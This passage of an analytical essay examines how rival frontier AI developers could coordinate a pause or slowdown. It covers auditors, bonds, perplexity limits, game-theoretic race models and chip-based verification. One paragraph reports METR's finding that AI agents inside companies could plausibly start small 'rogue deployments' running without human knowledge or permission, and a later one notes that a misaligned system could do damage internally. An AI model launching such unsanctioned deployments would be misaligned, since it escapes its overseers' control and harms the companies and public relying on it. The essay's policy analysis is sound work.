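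Using several auditors would give developers more choice, but Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. More auditors would also produce more false alarms. If one auditor gives a false alarm 5% of the time and never misses a real danger, A and B need 67% confidence in each other after an alarm. With five such auditors, any of which could trigger the pause, they need 78%, assuming the auditors' errors are independent.

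In 2023, Alaga and Schuett could find only one organisation able to act as the shared auditor, ARC Evals. It became the non-profit METR later that year, and in early 2026 it carried out something like the testing half of their scheme. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months.

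Every developer could read that conclusion and see which of its rivals had taken part. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. These are good reasons for a rival to trust the result. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly to protect its working relationships with them. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

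The verdict was also in words rather than numbers, so one board might read "plausibly" and "small" as a 3% danger and another as 20%. When people interpret a public document differently, publishing it doesn't stop the chain of doubt. METR also gave each company a private report. If those reports were much more precise than the public one, the exercise may have improved private evidence more than public evidence, which could make restraint harder by the calculation above. However, each private report would be largely about that company's own systems.

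METR's later work shows why it is hard to make the public evidence more precise. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. A mediator can in principle solve this problem, because B can trust METR's conclusion without seeing A's secrets. However, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. B would therefore be trusting a judgement that another auditor couldn't be expected to reproduce.

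An auditor that holds several rivals' secrets is a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A serious leak could make rival companies much less willing to give the same auditor access to their systems.

### Deciding on the response first

METR's reports didn't commit anyone to act. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a way to obtain such commitments. A public authority would keep a list of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file a plan for each, giving the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would date the filings, put them in a standard form, and look for gaps and conflicts between them. Mengesha's aim is "creating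 common knowledge and curbing cheap talk".

Reading each other's plans could give A and B the confidence that a public finding alone doesn't. The paper also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contributed much less when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. That is another reason to write the trigger down precisely. But a developer that meant to race would have good reason to file a detailed plan to hold back, just as it would to send a false warning. Mengesha acknowledges this problem and suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act once a trigger was met.

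In the running example, at a danger of 15%, restraint becomes risk-dominant if a developer that races after the trigger forfeits a bond equal to 17.5% of the value of winning. If winning is worth a trillion dollars to a company, that bond is $175 billion. A $50 billion bond would lower the required confidence only from 63% to 59%. A bond that companies would realistically accept could help two developers who already nearly trusted each other, but probably not two who were suspicious of each other. Someone would also have to verify whether a company had held back, which is a separate problem.

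Mengesha notes that existing safety policies focus on triggers inside each company. The paper describes one conditional rule under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. Rivals can learn from such a rule how the company would respond to their racing, but A and B each mostly need to know how the other would respond to bad news.

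*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of frontier development. The first three would produce evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own word, and the other two would limit what developers could do. The plan would also let the government block risky training.

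If a binding law let a regulator stop both A and B, the finding would have to convince the regulator, but A would no longer need to be 63% sure of how B would react to it, as it does in a voluntary pause. This works only for developers under the same law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. The Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of Congress in January, but the White House may resist. Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would let one government tell the other about an incident, but the credibility problem would remain unless somebody both sides trusted could check the incident.

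Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps in the meantime. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who will have access like that of its own risk teams and will report incidents. Rivals could then learn of a danger soon after Anthropic does. It is less clear what Anthropic would then do. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The trigger for this if-then plan is a belief inside the company, which rivals can't observe. Amodei also considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, so the restraint on offer is a slower pace.

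### A number everyone can see

OpenAI's proposal starts from perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is easier to measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A developer can test it before the model receives its later training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

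OpenAI published the figures even though, as Pachocki remarked, they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Taking turns like this can make disclosure easier.

The great advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that it is a number. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises difficulties that Pachocki himself listed, including that results are hard to compare between companies and that the measure doesn't count progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it, since one could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and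 so predicted ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of setting the pace.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, and a cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates how much this stage can add with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at the same perplexity, reasoning models whose weights anyone can download still improved about half as fast as the best models did. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is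 far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

A more basic difficulty for A and B is that perplexity measures what a model can do, while their payoffs depend on whether a model does what its developer wants. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers, especially since reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, as Lorica notes. If both developers cross a limit, and A thinks the danger there is 15% while B thinks it is 5%, the published perplexity gives them no reason to revise those estimates, and B still prefers to race whatever A does.

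Developers could use perplexity to decide when to stop and check, if they agreed on a limit. They would then need other evidence to decide whether it was safe to go on. In Pachocki's proposal, that decision depends on the milestone in understanding and monitoring, which is much harder to define than the limit.

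## Verification that rivals are holding back

Suppose an auditor puts the danger at 15%, A and B both accept the figure, and each promises to hold back. Neither can see inside the other's data centres. If A keeps its promise while B trains in secret, A is 0.85 worse off than if it had raced too. So A still needs to be 63% sure that B will keep its promise before it holds back.

A suffers that full loss only if it discovers the breach too late to respond. If it finds out early, it can start racing again. Suppose quick detection cuts the loss to a quarter of its size, or about 0.21 at a danger of 15%. Restraint is then risk-dominant when the harm from racing against a restrained rival, 10d − 1, is greater than (1 − d)/4. This lowers the threshold for d from about 18% to 5/41, or about 12%. At a danger of 15%, the required confidence falls from 63% to 30%.

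This counts only the benefit to the developer that keeps its word, but detection also makes cheating less rewarding. If B can restart as soon as it sees A racing, A might gain only a quarter of the advantage it expected from racing alone. The required confidence then falls to a quarter of its original level at every degree of danger, or to 16% when d is 15%. Even when d is 5%, where a developer would previously have raced whatever its rival did, it would now hold back if it were at least 53% confident in its rival. Good monitoring of conduct can therefore partly make up for poor information about danger, because a worried A has less to fear from a B that has found no evidence of danger.

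A monitor's reliability matters as well as its speed. On the first, more cautious calculation, a monitor that misses three in ten breaches leaves A with nearly half the original loss on average, and restraint becomes risk-dominant only at about 14%.

### Stopping when the rival may not notice

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), which preceded *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines what happens when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. As in the later paper, each firm profits from being ahead, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Unlike in the later paper, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

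If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race can go. At some level of technology, the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. At that level, either firm can safely stop first, because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

If news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival only after a random delay, the first firm to stop loses ground while the rival keeps racing, and both remain in danger. A firm that has heard nothing also can't be sure whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. If the average delay is long enough, a firm never does better by stopping first when its rival is waiting for news. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow news does not make disaster inevitable.

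In the paper's example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the race continues. Measured against current profits, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the rival takes more than 15 units on average to notice that the firm has stopped. At an average delay of 15 units, the rival has about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster. Stopping first can be worthwhile even at those odds because the firm risks losing 0.44 for a chance to gain almost 9. If the hazard were 0.55 per unit of time instead of 1, the longest average delay at which stopping first is worthwhile would fall from 15 units to 6.

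With faster detection, each firm faces a different temptation, which is to let the other stop first, because the second to stop gains a little ground during the delay. Both may therefore wait. But the gain from waiting shrinks as detection improves, while every moment of joint racing harms both firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

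### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop after seeing it stop. *Racing to Ruin* then allows each firm to suspect that the other will never stop. The paper calls a firm that never stops "crazy", but a developer whose tests had found nothing might behave the same way for good reasons. Trust here means the odds that the rival is willing to stop, so odds of 0.09 are a probability of about 8%.

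Two willing firms can stop in either of two ways. They can both stop on a known date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it gets the news. The paper's formulas give these average payoffs at trust odds of 0.09:

| Detection rate (average delay) | Stop on the known date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
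| 0.3 (3.3 units) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 (1 unit) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 (0.5 units) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The payoffs for stopping on the date and for racing until confirmation assume that a willing rival stops on the date. The payoffs for stopping first and for racing forever assume that a willing rival waits for news.

When detection is slow, a firm that waits for proof spends a long time in danger, so it does better to keep to the agreed date. Once the detection rate passes about 0.43, proof comes soon enough that each firm would rather wait for it, and so neither stops. Stopping first is still not worthwhile, because the rival is unlikely to be willing to stop and, even if willing, would take too long to learn that the firm had stopped. It becomes worthwhile only when the rate passes about 1.79. Between the two rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster.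 Cutting the average delay from three units to one would therefore make a workable agreement fail, while cutting it to half a unit would give the firms another way to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, a firm can benefit from stopping first, so the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold for high trust divided by the actual trust odds.

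At a detection rate of 2, the threshold is about 0.086, so with trust odds of 0.09, the limit is high: two willing firms could still race forever up to 90% of the time. Instant detection would lower the limit only to 30%. Each firm can keep hoping that the other will stop first, and the longer neither stops, the more each doubts that the other ever will. If the firms instead thought a rival was equally likely to be willing or unwilling, the limit would be below 1% at either detection speed.

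In the running example, A gives B a 60% chance of being worried, which is odds of 1.5. That is far above every threshold just mentioned, but the comparison makes A and B's position look better than it is. Very little trust is enough in the paper's example because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. The reversal probably applies to AI better than the particular numbers do. Two developers planning to stop on the same day should be wary of adding a clause that lets each confirm the other's stop before making its own.

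### Progress inside the laboratory

A slowdown is harder to observe than a complete stop, because a company that has promised to go slowly will still be training models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a lag between a company's internal capability and what it deploys. Rivals see only the deployed models, so a company can accelerate for the whole lag before anyone responds. It keeps the lead it has built even if its rival then races at full speed.

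Under Proposition 4, pacing cannot survive any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive every lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never rises as high as the upper cutoff. Joint racing remains possible at every lag.

With the profit and safety values from the earlier worked case, the longest tolerable lag is 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If full-speed development would double a company's profits every year while its rival stood still, these limits would be about 21 months and 3 months. The underlying values are only illustrative, but under them a six-month lag would be harmless at the higher hazard and would make pacing unsustainable at the lower one.

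The model may understate the problem because it assumes that only deployed AI systems bring profit or danger. Real companies use their unreleased systems to help build the next ones, so a hidden lead could grow during the lag, and a misaligned system could do damage inside the company before any customer used it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators such as METR who work inside them. The evaluators would have to tell the rival promptly. If they reported only to a regulator, or published their findings six months later, A would learn about B's acceleration no sooner than it would without them.

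### Who should stop first?

A dispute in autumn 2026 over whether a worried company should stop by itself was partly about these questions. The essayist Scott Alexander argued against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of SURA in which its supporters want companies, employees and countries to stop whether or not others continue, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway."

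In a reply that Pace (2026) reproduces in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If bargaining fails, he doesn't want the more careful side to surrender, which he compares to a country giving up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

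The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a company stops training on its own terms and resumes if the others don't follow. During the pause, its staff work on alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. Alexander's nuclear comparison fits this plan less well, since the company keeps the models it already has and can start training again.

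In the running example, at a danger of 15%, A gets −1.35 if both race. If A publicly stops for good, it gets 0 if B follows and −2.20 if B keeps racing. If both would otherwise be certain to race, A therefore does better by stopping when B is at least 39% likely to follow. If A would instead resume when B doesn't follow, after losing only a quarter as much ground, B needs to be only 14% likely to follow.

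Both figures are well below the 63% that A needs when the two choose at the same time. In a simultaneous choice, A has to consider that racing might give it an advantage over a restrained B. When A moves first, its alternative to stopping is a race with B. A worried B would also do better to stop once it could see that A had stopped, and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is worried. Mutual restraint can therefore succeed if A visibly stops first, even though private doubts ruled it out when both chose at the same time.

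Alexander's objection is stronger if the company that stops is the safer one. Suppose company A puts the danger from its own AI at 10% and the danger from B's at 20%. Stopping permanently then makes sense only if B is at least 50% likely to follow, because if B continues, the more dangerous company wins the race. For a pause that A can end, the threshold is 20%. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent stop than against Irving's plan, but a company that thinks its rivals are very unlikely to follow still has reason to reject both.

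A temporary pause is also weaker evidence of worry than a permanent stop. If A put the danger at 5% and thought B 60% likely to follow, A would lose by stopping permanently, so B could take a permanent stop as evidence that A was really worried. But A would gain from starting a temporary pause. Once B had joined, A could gain more by secretly resuming, unless B would notice quickly. B would therefore have to keep monitoring A long after the announcement.

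Irving's other argument is against promises of the form "we will pause if you do", which Alexander had treated as easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. Irving replies that a company making such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing or will do, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. This is a good objection, but it also applies to his own plan, in which a company pauses and promises to resume if the others don't follow. That company must decide whether the others have followed, probably with incomplete evidence of their training, so verification would help with either plan.

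Alexander's fallback, which he calls Plan C, needs verification most urgently. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the companies most concerned about alignment would first extend their lead over everyone else, then pause together when AI was about to become dangerously capable, and release an aligned system just before their competitors caught up. Buterin objects mainly to the ethics of trusting one small group to race on everyone's behalf. The plan also postpones the joint pause until progress may be at its fastest, when a company could gain more from a week of undetected cheating than from a month of it today.

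*Racing to Ruin* doesn't settle the dispute, because the firms in its model can't restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat to resume could make them stop earlier, but similar threats could also keep a race going beyond the ceiling. The two also conjecture that if a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, a firm that stops first might embolden its rival by lowering the rival's risk of disaster.

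Governments could also stop first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A pause that China didn't join could therefore last only for the opening stage of a negotiation, and the two governments would need to agree quickly on what each could observe of the other.

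### What chips and data centres can reveal

Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies make these chips, and the data centres that hold them need a lot of electricity and cooling. A rival can use sales records, satellite images and power consumption to estimate how much computing a developer has, and can often see a new site months before it opens. The rival will find it much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because a company can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a model without changing anything visible.

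Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's training records. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of chips outside the system.

A small sample can be enough to catch a large run. Suppose B secretly uses a tenth of its registered chips for forbidden training, and inspectors examine 50 registered chips at random each month. If the records are trustworthy, inspectors will miss the run in only about one month in 200. If B uses 1% of its chips, they will take two and a half months on average to find the run, though B will also make slower progress. This sampling cannot detect a run on unregistered chips.

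Hardware-enabled guarantees could be faster. These are features of the chips, or of sealed equipment around them, that let an owner prove how it is using the chips without handing over its models. A chip could sign a record of its work or confirm its approximate location. It could also block connections to more than an agreed number of other chips, or shut down unless every party to an agreement renewed the chip's licence. A signed record might reach a rival within hours. A chip that blocked forbidden work would remove the detection delay, provided nobody could tamper with it.

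That condition is hard to meet when the owner physically holds the chip and has a strong reason to break the seal. Most chips already in use would need extra equipment or replacement. A government would also have to trust hardware made in a rival country, which might contain a hidden way to spy on the government or switch the hardware off. The tools for a verified slowdown are evidently not ready, since July's open letter from AI company employees called for an international effort to develop them.

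Even complete computing records may not show whether a developer is keeping its promise to pause, depending on what it promised. Irving allows a company to define its pause as stopping all its frontier training runs, or as stopping small-scale capability research too. Large training runs leave plenty of evidence on the chips, but a few researchers testing a better training method may leave almost none, and their discovery could make the next large run much more powerful once training resumes.

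Reinforcement learning also makes verification difficult, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which can look from the outside like producing answers for customers. Under Irving's plan, staff would move to product work, which would keep the cost of the pause low but also keep many chips busy. Inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary use from disguised training and from AI agents doing the research that staff had given up.

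A verified halt to training doesn't remove the danger from models that already exist. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a case in which the risk persists after both firms stop. A severe but constant risk cannot end that race, because a firm bears it whether or not it stops. Only the additional risk from going further gives a firm a reason to stop. Two developers worried about the models they already run would therefore each need evidence of how the other uses and contains its models, as well as evidence about its training.

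Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a developer resumes racing after any alarm, and each month the monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each of the two developers. Even if both kept to the pause, it would have about a 21% chance of collapsing within a year. Investigating each alarm before acting would prevent most of these failures but lengthen the delay in catching a real breach.

The monitoring should also be open, because if B doesn't know that A has seen B's idle data centres, B may still expect A to race. A developer that has really stopped has good reason to welcome it, since stopping benefits that developer only if its rival notices.

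### When revealing capabilities backfires

Monitoring that shows whether B is holding back may also show how advanced B's technology is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, and finds that revealing capabilities can either calm a race or intensify it.

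Revealing capabilities can make two rival developers either less careful or more careful. Suppose that neglecting safety raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points if the two are level, but by only two points if one is far ahead. While capabilities are secret, each developer thinks the two cases are equally likely, so each expects an average gain of 11 points. If the extra danger is as bad as losing 15 points, both take care while capabilities are secret but cut corners once they learn that they are level. If the extra danger is only as bad as losing eight points, both cut corners while capabilities are secret but stop once they learn that one is far ahead.

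An agreement can avoid some of this by limiting what the monitor reports. For a complete pause, A needs to know only whether B is training, not how good B's models are. For a slower pace, the evaluators could report whether each developer was within an agreed limit and keep the measurements private. But if both developers were close to the limit, they could learn even from that short report that they were level.
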